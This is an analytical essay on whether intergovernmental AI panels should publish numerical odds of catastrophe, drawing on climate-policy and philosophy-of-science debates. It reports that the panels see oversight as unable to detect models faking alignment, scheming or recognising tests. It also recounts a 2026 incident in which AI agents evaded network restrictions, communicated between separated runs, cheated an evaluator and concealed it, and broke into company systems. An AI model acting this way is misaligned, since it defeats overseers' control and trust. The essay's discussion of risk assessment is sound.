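# Whether Intergovernmental AI Panels Should Publish Numerical Probabilities of Catastrophe

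## The international AI panels and what they have said about the odds

Two international groups of scientists now assess artificial intelligence (AI) for the world's governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and has had two editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a first short brief in September. Both groups warn of catastrophes in which people could lose control of AI systems or someone could use one to kill on a very large scale. Both describe the likelihood of these events in words. Whether they should also give governments numbers, such as one in ten or one in ten thousand, is unsettled and depends partly on what kind of bodies they are.

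### The International AI Safety Report

The leaders who met at Bletchley Park asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks and includes the models behind chatbots. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the project. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), drew on more than 100 experts and narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what the systems can do. The first edition had also covered topics such as bias, privacy and copyright.

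Governments commissioned this project but do not sign the text, so "intergovernmental" slightly overstates their role. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of an Expert Advisory Panel. The published list of nominators includes China, India, the European Union and the UN, but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback. The writers kept full discretion over the text and make no policy recommendations. Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text.

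### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The resolution followed up the Global Digital Compact, a technology agreement that member states adopted in 2024. In February 2026 the Assembly voted to appoint the 40-member panel, a step Secretary-General António Guterres called "foundational" (Euronews, 2026). According to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), members serve in a personal capacity, the UN secretariat supports their scientific work but does not direct it, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings.

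Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent panels would be.

The members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half, Ressa said at its launch on 1 July 2026 (United Nations transcript). Governments received it days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva at which states discuss what to do about AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced at the launch that its first comprehensive report will follow in 2027. According to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the comprehensive report will inform a second Dialogue in New York that May. The panel issues thematic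 briefs on pressing subjects between its annual reports.

Two features of the UN panel's mandate would affect any probability it publishes. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says its task is to document "scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements" while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Bengio defended that restraint at the launch, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. The resolution also confines the panel to the non-military domain, and its members interpret this as excluding chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military. A UN figure for the risk of a biological catastrophe would therefore cover only part of the total risk, because it would leave out states' own weapons programmes.

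### Loss of control, misuse and the evidence dilemma

Under the definition that the UN panel adopted in September 2026, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system if they cannot depend on being able to steer it, restrict it or shut it down. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition in the Safety Report, covering scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If engineers struggled for a week to shut down a system and then succeeded, the episode could meet the UN definition but not the Safety Report's. Because the UN definition is broader, loss of control is at least as probable under it as under the Safety Report's.

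Mass-casualty misuse is the deliberate use of AI to kill or injure very large numbers of people, for example with a biological weapon. The AI may do exactly what its user asks. The danger comes from the user's intentions and from how much the system adds to the user's abilities.

Nobody can calculate the chance of either event from past frequencies, because there is no long run of similar cases to count. Any number would be a subjective probability, a figure from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person or group believes an event will happen, given what they know. Two careful people can reach different figures from the same evidence without either making an arithmetic mistake. That does not make such figures arbitrary, because with enough forecasts one can test their calibration, which is how closely the stated odds match the outcomes. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives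 a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Forecasts of global catastrophe are hard to test this way because there are few, if any, outcomes to compare them with.

Both bodies present their work as help with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to gather. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel cites the Safety Report on this dilemma but puts more emphasis on the danger of waiting, warning that by the time the evidence exists "it might be too late".

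Officials facing this dilemma must act before the evidence is conclusive, so they would seem to have an obvious use for probabilities. But scientists have little evidence on which to base them. Bengio and colleagues write that a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". It is hard to see how an institution could do that without at least a rough idea of the likelihood.

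### Words in place of odds

In January 2025, the first Safety Report said that some experts considered loss of control implausible and others considered it likely. This was a useful account of the field, but it gave a minister looking for guidance a range that covers nearly every probability.

The executive summary of the 2026 edition focuses on what AI can do at present. "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks," Bengio and colleagues write of loss of control, but they add that the systems are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Their judgement about current systems rests on evidence published before December 2025 and applies to the systems of that time. For the years to 2030, the summary calls it plausible that progress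 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, but gives no probabilities for these outcomes.

The summary reports that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That phrase reveals little about the odds, since a company that put the chance at 1% and one that put it at 40% could both truthfully have used it. The summary also says it is difficult to assess whether material barriers, such as the need for equipment and ingredients, still hold back would-be attackers. It gives no probability that models would help novices or that these barriers would fail.

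The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no probability of loss of control or of a biological attack. The panel writes that the risk of loss of control "grows significantly" as systems gain agency. It explains that current oversight cannot reliably detect when a system fakes agreement with its trainers' aims, schemes towards its own goals or recognises that it is being tested. It also points to AI developers' growing use of AI to write code, a feedback loop that in its view "increases the likelihood of loss of control". Both statements describe a rising risk without giving its starting level, so readers cannot tell whether it is still tiny, as it would be after tripling from one in a million, or an emergency, as it would be after tripling from one in ten.

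The panel is more candid about why it gives no odds for biological misuse, which it lists among the subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". It writes that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy a bioengineered agent, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to an intentional pandemic remain poorly understood. Loss of control is not on that list, although elsewhere in the report the panel calls keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem.

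In his own statement at the launch, Bengio said that "science currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. That is compatible with any probability of catastrophe above zero. Aviation engineers cannot guarantee that a given flight will land safely either, but the two cases differ in how large the remaining risk is and how well anyone understands it. Bengio's statement does not indicate how large the risk is. Forty people had to agree on the panel's text, which Ressa described to reporters as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", so readers cannot infer the members' private estimates from it.

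By September the panel could draw on a real event. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little human supervision) got around network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had long named for loss of control had now come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

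Even so, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to give odds, and this time it said so openly. On the web page for its 21 September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel says that the brief "does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control". Its press release adds that the brief does not treat this uncertainty "as evidence that these systems will stay controllable". This guards against the common error of assuming that an unknown probability is a low one, but it doesn't help governments decide how far above zero to put their own estimates.

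Together, the February and September texts suggest that scientific concern rose during 2026. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems could not pose the risk under their stricter definition of it. In September the UN panel wrote that stopping the incident gave no assurance that humans could reliably keep agents under control "today". Comparing the texts cannot establish how much the incident should have changed anyone's estimate.

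### Where the panels do use numbers

Neither body avoids forecasts in general. The 2026 Safety Report includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and capability forecasts that Bengio and colleagues developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and collects expert predictions. Bengio writes in his foreword that they included these to help policymakers grasp the range of outcomes "despite the uncertainty involved". These forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, and forecasting the harm it will cause would be a further step.

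The UN panel went further on economics. It noted that forecasts of AI's effect on the economy span an order of magnitude, and it cited a large exercise that gathered estimates from economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and people with a strong forecasting record. The economists' median forecast was that United States total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would grow by about 1.2% a year by 2030, or by 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. The panel also reported that most of the disagreement arises within each scenario for AI progress rather than between scenarios.

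The panel lists both productivity and biological misuse as evidence gaps on which it felt unable to draw confident conclusions, but it printed the experts' median for productivity and no figure for biological misuse. Weak evidence alone cannot explain the difference, and the panel does not give its reasons. One respectable reason could be that statistical agencies measure productivity every year, so forecasters will find out how wrong they were, whereas a probability of catastrophe concerns a single event that may never occur. The panel may also have known of no survey on biological risk that it trusted.

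### What "publishing a number" can mean

The productivity example also shows that a panel's report can include a number the panel did not estimate itself. People who argue about whether the panels should "give odds" often mean different things by that phrase.

The most demanding option is for the panel to publish its own figure, such as "we judge the probability of loss of control before 2040 to be 3%" (the number is invented). The members would have to agree on the figure or on a pooling rule, a formula for combining their individual probabilities into one. The panel's reputation would then depend on the result.

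Reporting a survey would be less demanding. The panel would print the median and spread of estimates collected by other researchers, and would vouch for the survey's quality without adopting its answer. It did this for productivity, and the approach fits easily within a mandate to document consensus and disagreement. However, readers may mistake the figure for the panel's own view.

A panel can also publish a number indirectly by using a likelihood band, a verbal term that a published standard ties to a numerical range. If the standard defines "remote" as 1 to 5%, a panel that calls an event remote is giving it a probability of 1 to 5%. The members need to agree only on a band, which is easier than agreeing on a single number. The preliminary report uses no such standard, so readers can interpret "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" as implying different probabilities.

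An objection to one of these practices may not apply to another. Someone who thinks that 40 scientists should not announce a joint figure of 3% could still want them to report what a well-run survey found. The UN panel describes its mandate as excluding policy recommendations and military applications, but the description does not rule out probabilities in any of these forms.

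## What a probability of AI catastrophe is a probability of

Before a panel could publish a probability of AI catastrophe in any of these forms, its members would have to specify the event, the period in which it might happen, what governments are assumed to do in the meantime and whose information the estimate rests on. Without these details, the probability has no definite value, and two scientists could give estimates of 10% and 0.1% without disagreeing about anything.

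### The event, the horizon and the estimator

Many published estimates concern human extinction, but a government would also want to know about a disaster that killed a million people. The gap between the two probabilities depends on how fast disasters become rarer as they grow. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the death tolls followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths made an attack rarer by about the same factor. If that factor were ten, an attack that killed at least a million people would be 8,000 times as likely as one that killed all eight billion. If it were a hundred, the ratio would be 64 million. titotal extended the fitted line to extinction and got a probability of three in a billion over 50 years, but told readers not to take the answer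 very seriously because the line runs so far beyond the data.

Nobody has such a curve for AI, and its shape would depend on how the disaster happens. Someone worried about engineered pathogens considers a wide range of death tolls possible, up to extinction. Someone who thinks an uncontrollable AI system would kill everyone will give at least a million deaths and extinction nearly the same probability. Loss of control is a different event, since an episode could meet the UN panel's definition and harm no one.

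The time horizon matters about as much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median probability of 3% to extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over the 78 years, that comes to about 0.2% for any five-year period. But an even spread is a strong assumption. Two people who agree on the probability by 2100 could differ a hundredfold about the next five years if one expects dangerously capable systems within a few years, and so puts much of the century's risk there, while the other expects them in the 2070s.

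An estimate also needs to be labelled with who made it and when. The 2026 Safety Report covers evidence up to December 2025, so a group that relied on it would not have known about the incidents at OpenAI the following summer. Developers know how their unreleased models behave in tests, while outside scientists often do not, so an engineer at one of these companies and a member of the UN panel could give different probabilities even if both were well calibrated. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, called probability assessments of climate change "always subjective, conditional and provisional", which applies at least as well to AI.

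### The dispute over the IPCC's scenarios

Deciding what to assume about policy is harder, because the people who read the figure also make the policy. Climate scientists debated a similar question about 25 years ago.

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100. *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections* (O'Neill, 2003) describes how six modelling teams produced the numbers from four storylines about how the world might develop, for example with more or less globalisation. Every scenario assumed that governments would adopt no climate policy, yet emissions in 2100 were about 5 billion tonnes of carbon in one prominent scenario and 30 billion in another. The IPCC described the scenarios as "equally sound" and declined to say which were likelier.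 When it used them to project warming over the century, it got a range of 1.4 to 5.8°C, compared with a previous maximum of 3.5°C. It could not say how likely any part of the new range was.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that combating global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. Two of the scenarios' makers, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Nature* two months later. Their *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* argued that scientists should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. They held that human choices do not have probabilities in the way that natural events do, and that separate probabilities for population, economic growth, technology and diet would not be enough either, because scientists would also need probabilities for how these interact. They feared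 the "dismissal of uncertainty in favour of spuriously constructed 'expert' opinion" (quoted by O'Neill).

Schneider replied in 2002 that if experts didn't give probabilities, policymakers and other users would supply their own, without the techniques that help experts control known biases in judgement. Many users did, according to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report of the US Climate Change Science Program. They counted scenarios or assumed that every value in the range was equally likely. One pair of researchers gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight and arrived at warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. With that method, adding a few high-emission scenarios to the set would have raised the calculated probability of severe warming without any new evidence about the world.

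The scenario makers also had a practical defence. According to the IPCC (2007), they explained that the lead authors unanimously thought no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted to survive review. An AI panel would face the same difficulty today, with less settled science to draw on.

Afterwards the IPCC took a middle course. Its 2007 assessment of climate science gave separate probability distributions of warming for three of the emissions scenarios, but no probabilities for the scenarios themselves (IPCC 2007). In slides for a side event at UN climate talks, the IPCC (2023) still held that the likelihood of an individual scenario "cannot be defined", though it had by then acknowledged in its sixth assessment that the highest-emission scenarios looked unlikely.

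O'Neill gives a good reason for splitting the problem this way. Experts find it hard to put odds on economic growth over several decades, partly because nobody knows whether trade barriers will rise or fall. The judgement is easier if they can assume that barriers fall, because there are fewer futures to consider. Nakicenovic stayed sceptical of consensus probabilities. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) proposed starting from the available policies and asking how likely severe damage would have to be before a government should abandon one policy for another.

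*Global-Change Scenarios* found the case for probabilities strongest where a scenario comes down to one measurable quantity and weakest for rich stories about society. AI catastrophe does not clearly fit either case. "At least a million deaths from AI by 2040" is a simple outcome, but the ways of getting there depend on decisions by companies, voters and governments.

### A forecast that changes its own accuracy

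One of those decisions might be a response to the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act. Suppose also that alarming figures make governments more willing to act, so the chance that they act is eight times the figure the panel publishes.

If the panel publishes 10%, governments have an 80% chance of acting, and the overall risk falls to 3.6%. If the panel corrects its figure to 3.6%, the chance of action drops to 29% and the risk climbs back to 7.7%. Only one figure is still accurate after publication. Call it p. The overall risk is 10% minus 8 percentage points times the chance of action, which gives

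p = 0.10 − 0.08 × 8p

and so p = 0.10/1.64, or about 6.1%. At that figure governments act with a probability of 49%.

The 6.1% figure is self-consistent but close to useless for the decision. The risk is 10% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act, and it is not 6.1% in either case. A minister deciding whether to act needs to know the eight-point difference, which the single figure doesn't show. A self-consistent figure also may not exist. If governments acted if and only if the published figure was at least 5%, publishing such a figure would lower the risk to 2% and publishing a lower one would leave it at 10%, so no published figure would match the resulting risk.

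Publishing two conditional probabilities avoids this problem. An estimate of "10% without action and 2% with it" remains correct whichever course governments choose. It also prevents the circular reasoning that *Global-Change Scenarios* warns against, in which an analyst assumes strict emissions cuts, finds that emissions stay low, and concludes that strict cuts are unnecessary. With a single AI figure, a politician could similarly cite a low risk as a reason to scrap the rules that had made it low.

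That report nevertheless argued that people made too much of self-affecting forecasts. For a forecast of global emissions to affect its own outcome, it would have to sway its readers strongly, and they would have to sway the whole world's emissions. Scenarios without probabilities influence people too. The report took the problem more seriously where scientists prepare scenarios in close consultation with national policymakers. The AI panels write for governments, and a small number of companies build the most capable systems, so a few governments could change the risk a good deal. An eightfold response to a panel's figure is surely too strong, but the case for conditional figures does not depend on it. If publication had no effect and the chance of action were one half, the overall figure would be 6%, and the minister would be no better off.

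An unconditional figure is useful to planners who cannot influence the risk. The manager of a port cannot change global emissions and can reasonably plan for whatever mix of policies seems likely. A civil-defence agency in a country with no major AI developer is in much the same position, but the governments that could regulate the developers are not, because their own decisions could change the risk.

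### What the condition should say

Conditional figures can also mislead if the panel words the condition carelessly. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and strict rules would halve the risk of catastrophe either way, from 2% to 1% in the easy case and from 20% to 10% in the hard one. Governments tend to act when they are frightened, so they adopt the rules 10% of the time in the easy case and 90% of the time in the hard one. The probability of catastrophe is then 9.1% among futures where governments adopt the rules and 3.8% among those where they don't. The rules look harmful because governments mostly adopt them when the risk is already high.

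Both figures correctly state how likely a catastrophe is if the rules pass or fail. A government considering the rules has a different question, which is how likely a catastrophe would be if it did or didn't adopt them now, before anyone knows which case is true. That probability is 5.5% with the rules and 11% without them. A panel would have to tell both its forecasters and its readers that it meant the second question.

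A more basic objection is that AI has no clean "no action" baseline. Climate has a fairly natural one, since a power company has little reason of its own to cut its carbon dioxide emissions without a policy requiring it. AI developers work on reliability and control even without a policy, because they want their products to do what customers ask. Nobody expects a world in which AI becomes vastly more capable without any effort to make it safer, so a probability of catastrophe in that world would be of little use to a government.

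The criticism of "no safety effort" as a condition is fair, but a panel could choose a better one, such as "no new binding rules after 1 January 2027", and leave its experts to judge what companies would do voluntarily. Those judgements would bring some human behaviour back into the estimate. Climate baselines have a milder form of the same weakness, because any emissions scenario contains some assumption about policy. The condition also becomes less believable the longer it has to hold. The scenarios in the IPCC's sixth assessment leave out the influence of climate damage on how societies develop. "No new rules until 2060" would similarly assume that governments don't respond to decades of AI accidents, so a shorter horizon would make the baseline more believable.

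### The model's answer and the forecaster's

Suppose a panel has fixed the event, the horizon and the policy. Its figure could still mean two things. It might be the output of a calculation, or it might be what the members believe once they allow for the calculation being wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the relation between them. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

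P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. In their example, a report puts a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a flaw, and one in a thousand that the disaster happens if it does. The reader's probability should be just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

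One in a thousand is not too high an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

They add that the correction matters little when the calculated probability is already moderate, changing 10% to perhaps 10.001%. That holds when the argument is almost certainly sound, but no model of AI catastrophe is that reliable. Suppose a model puts the risk at 0.1%, but a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong and would put the risk at 2% if it were. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 0.67%, nearly seven times the model's. Doubt about a model is not in itself a reason to expect a higher risk, though, because the same doubts would lower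 a model's estimate of 40% to about 29%.

Forecasters often estimate AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, which can make the estimate too low if they overlook correlations between the steps. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Trump won it, and Silver later accepted that his reasoning had been faulty. titotal thinks the most likely error was overlooking how strongly success at one stage was correlated with success at the next. The steps to an AI catastrophe may well be correlated too, because a system capable enough to deceive its overseers is probably also better at resisting them.

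Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical because no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so anyone who allows for that chance has to guess. Ord and colleagues accept the premise, but think that even a crude guess about error is better than a figure that ignores it. They seem right for a reader who has to form some view. For a panel, "the model gives 0.1%" and "we believe 0.7%" are therefore separate statements, and the second rests on the members' judgement even if the first came from a computer.

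### One number or a range

That judgement may not amount to a single number. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the percentage probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. These people probably had no definite probability in mind before they were asked. Experts' answers may be more stable, but experts can also find that the evidence rules out 0.01% and 60% and does not settle whether the probability is 1% or 10%.

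An imprecise probability reports that state of mind directly, as a range such as 1% to 10%, without weighting the values within it. If a forecaster could say how plausible each value was, as a bell curve does, they could average the values into one ordinary probability. The IPCC uses "deep uncertainty" for cases in which scientists know the possible outcomes but have only imprecise probabilities for them. It sees an advantage in giving a range in these cases, because decision-makers remain free to apply their own views on precaution. The problem is not unique to AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

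The drawback of a range is that it may not settle a decision. If a safety rule is worth adopting only when the risk exceeds 4%, a range of 1 to 10% doesn't determine whether to adopt it. Under some theories of imprecise probability, the two options are then incomparable. Choosing between them requires a further principle, such as planning for the upper end of the range.

Ranges need particular care when they are also conditional. Suppose experts put the risk at 4 to 20% without a rule and 2 to 10% with it. These are the ranges one would get if every expert believed that the rule halved the risk and they disagreed only about how high the risk was without it. But because the ranges overlap, a hurried reader might conclude that the rule could have no effect. A panel whose experts held these views would need to publish the halving as well as the two ranges, since it is the one thing they agree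 on.

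## The argument that decision-makers need the odds

A single number, a range and a pair of conditional estimates would all take a panel a good deal of work, and probably some internal argument. The case for publishing one of them anyway rests on four premises:

1. How a government should respond to a possible disaster depends on how likely the disaster is.
2. Words such as "plausible" do not tell the government how likely it is.
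3. If a panel gives no figure, less qualified people will supply one.
4. A probability leaves the value judgement to governments, so it suits a panel that is meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

Even if all four are true, a panel might still be unable to produce a figure good enough to use.

### Robust policies and the odds behind them

It seems obvious that choices under risk should depend on the odds. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives the example of a frozen lake. Someone who would enjoy an afternoon's skating exactly as much as they would hate a soaking should try the ice if they think it four times as likely to hold as to break, and stay on the bank if they think the reverse.

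According to the United Nations transcript, however, Bengio said at the launch of the UN panel's preliminary report that nobody knows whether AI will stall, keep its pace or accelerate as each version designs a better successor. He said decision-makers therefore need choices that are "robust" to all of these scenarios.

Experience with climate change gives this approach some support. Murphy (2008) wrote in *Probabilities aren't so scary* that climate modellers had worked "incredibly hard" for a decade to narrow their projections, yet the range had barely changed, so a planner who waits for precise odds may wait a long time. Dessai and Hulme reviewed whether planners adapting to climate change need probabilities and concluded that the question was still open. They thought the answer depended on the purpose of the analysis, its timescale and even the analyst's training.

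But even a robust policy can depend on odds that nobody has stated. Suppose a government has three options and AI will either stall or accelerate. The table gives invented numbers for the total loss from each option, which is the cost of the rules plus the harm they fail to prevent.

| Policy | Loss if AI stalls | Loss if AI accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 100 |
| Mandatory audits | 10 | 40 |
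| Strict licensing | 30 | 20 |

One robust approach is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That option is strict licensing, which never loses more than 30. Another approach is to compare each option with the best one available in the same scenario and pick the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. This leads to audits, which fall short by 10 if AI stalls and by 20 if it accelerates.

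A government that wanted the lowest average loss would adopt no new rules if it put the chance of acceleration below about 14%, choose audits between 14% and 50%, and choose licensing above 50%. Even if it never states a probability, a government that guards against the worst outcome chooses as if the chance were at least 50%, and one that minimises its shortfall chooses as if it were between 14% and 50%.

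The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally. Jeffrey cites the statistician Abraham Wald's proof that, under weak conditions, the worst-case rule recommends what someone would choose if they believed the least favourable probabilities. Jeffrey called the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", though he accepted that some situations call for it.

A minister can choose strict licensing without thinking that acceleration is likely, because she may be unwilling to gamble with her country's safety. But if she would drop licensing on learning that the chance of acceleration was one in a million, her choice depends on the odds.

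Choosing which scenarios to list also requires judging how likely they are. Governments don't look for an AI policy that is robust to an alien invasion, because an invasion is too unlikely. Bengio included acceleration because he thought it likely enough to matter.

Choosing a robust policy avoids the need for probabilities only when one policy does at least as well as the others in every scenario. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to look for something close to this, policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked in the comments whether the policies should not also do more good than harm if the risk is high. A measure worth having at zero risk may be far too weak at 10%, and whether to go further depends on the odds.

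The first premise therefore holds for expensive or restrictive measures, but it doesn't require much precision. The government in the example needs to know whether the probability is below 14%, between 14% and 50%, or above 50%. A rough range might be enough for that, since the government doesn't need to distinguish 20% from 23%.

### What "plausible" leaves out

Bengio called AI improving itself "just one plausible scenario", which could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance. In the example above, a 5% chance would justify no new rules, while a 60% chance would justify strict licensing.

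Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers do any better. They cite Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom), her personal probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimistic. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, and that everyone should drop the numbers.

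The story seems to show that words can hide a disagreement. Khan and her critics differed by a factor of about a thousand over what "techno-optimist" means, and they could notice this only because she gave a number. If she had used only the word, each listener could have assumed she meant the same thing by it as they did. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number alone doesn't make clear how large a risk is, and that few people are trained to weigh very small probabilities.

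Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, explore a standard that would help a panel choose between words and figures: advisers should say whatever they expect to make policymakers' degrees of belief most accurate, which in practice means closest to the advisers' own. A scientist who is 70% confident that a pollutant is toxic should use whatever words or figures leave the official about 70% confident. A bare "2%" would fail this standard if ministers took it to mean "no".

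Blessenohl and Sarikaya acknowledge that the standard seems to require a scientist to lie whenever a lie would leave the official with a more accurate belief. A panel that writes for every government at once could not tailor its wording to each reader anyway, but it could state the figure and compare it with a risk that officials already know how to handle.

### Who supplies the figure if the panel does not

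Khan already had a figure in mind, and it did not come from a UN panel. Schneider had warned in the climate debate that users would assign their own probabilities if experts did not. There is less evidence that this happens with AI, and most of it is anecdotes like Khan's, but officials have many estimates to draw on.

There are also reasons to distrust the people who produce these estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world. They also write that among AI safety researchers, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk. Critics of a prominent survey of AI researchers worry that its respondents differ from non-respondents.

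The UN panel's members include physicists, doctors, economists, a philosopher and a journalist, so a shared preoccupation with AI is less likely to skew their figure. But a doctor is not obviously better placed than an AI safety researcher to judge whether people will lose control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that nobody has special knowledge that would make their hunch more credible than anyone else's. If they are right, the panel's advantages would lie mostly in its procedure, because it could define the event properly, give its reasons and report how much its members disagreed.

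The premise also matters only if the panel's figure would replace worse ones. It probably would to some extent, because people who are unsure of a probability tend to start from a prominent estimate and adjust it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the published medians of the 2022 forecasting tournament to have this effect on later forecasters. But new estimates could then cluster around the panel's figure and look like independent support for it.

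Fear that worse numbers will be used instead might even tempt experts to publish a figure they do not believe. Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* describes climate experts who offer uncertainty estimates that they are not willing to "fully own". One prominent set of climate projections came with advice to use the probabilities only between the 10% and 90% levels, although the full range was available. A planner interested in typical summers could accept that limit, but an AI panel could not, because a catastrophe may well lie in the part that users are told to avoid.

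Decision-makers may rely on worse figures if a panel publishes none. That is a good reason for the panel to share its members' view of the odds if they have a considered one, but not to make one up.

### Whether a number leaves the values to governments

At the July launch, Bengio said that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. Ressa said that the panel's refusal to prescribe policy makes its report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" (United Nations transcript). A probability seems ideal for this division of labour, since scientists would estimate how likely a disaster is and governments would decide how much risk to accept.

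Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave value judgments to decision-makers. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they cannot. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

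Jeffrey answered that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough to justify vaccinating a pet monkey but not a child, so no single verdict suits both the vet and the doctor. If the scientist gives them a probability, each can decide whether to use the vaccine. The governments that read an AI panel's report differ at least as much as the vet and the doctor. Some host companies that stand to earn billions from AI, while others would bear part of the risk with little of the profit.

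Rudner had anticipated this answer. He wrote that determining that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. He still considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it, but thought they could not save Rudner's view.

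Jeffrey's reply is most convincing for private beliefs. A forecaster can be 70% confident of rain without having decided to be. But publishing a figure is a decision. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) uses this difference to revive Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments. An adviser has to express her belief in a form that others can use, and that form may not represent her belief accurately.

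Suppose a panel adopted the IPCC's scale, on which "exceptionally unlikely" means 0–1% and "very unlikely" means 0–10%. Consider a member who thinks the chance of catastrophe is about 1%, and possibly a little more. The narrower term could understate the risk and leave governments too relaxed, while the broader one covers her estimate but also a risk ten times as high. To choose, she has to judge which error would be worse.

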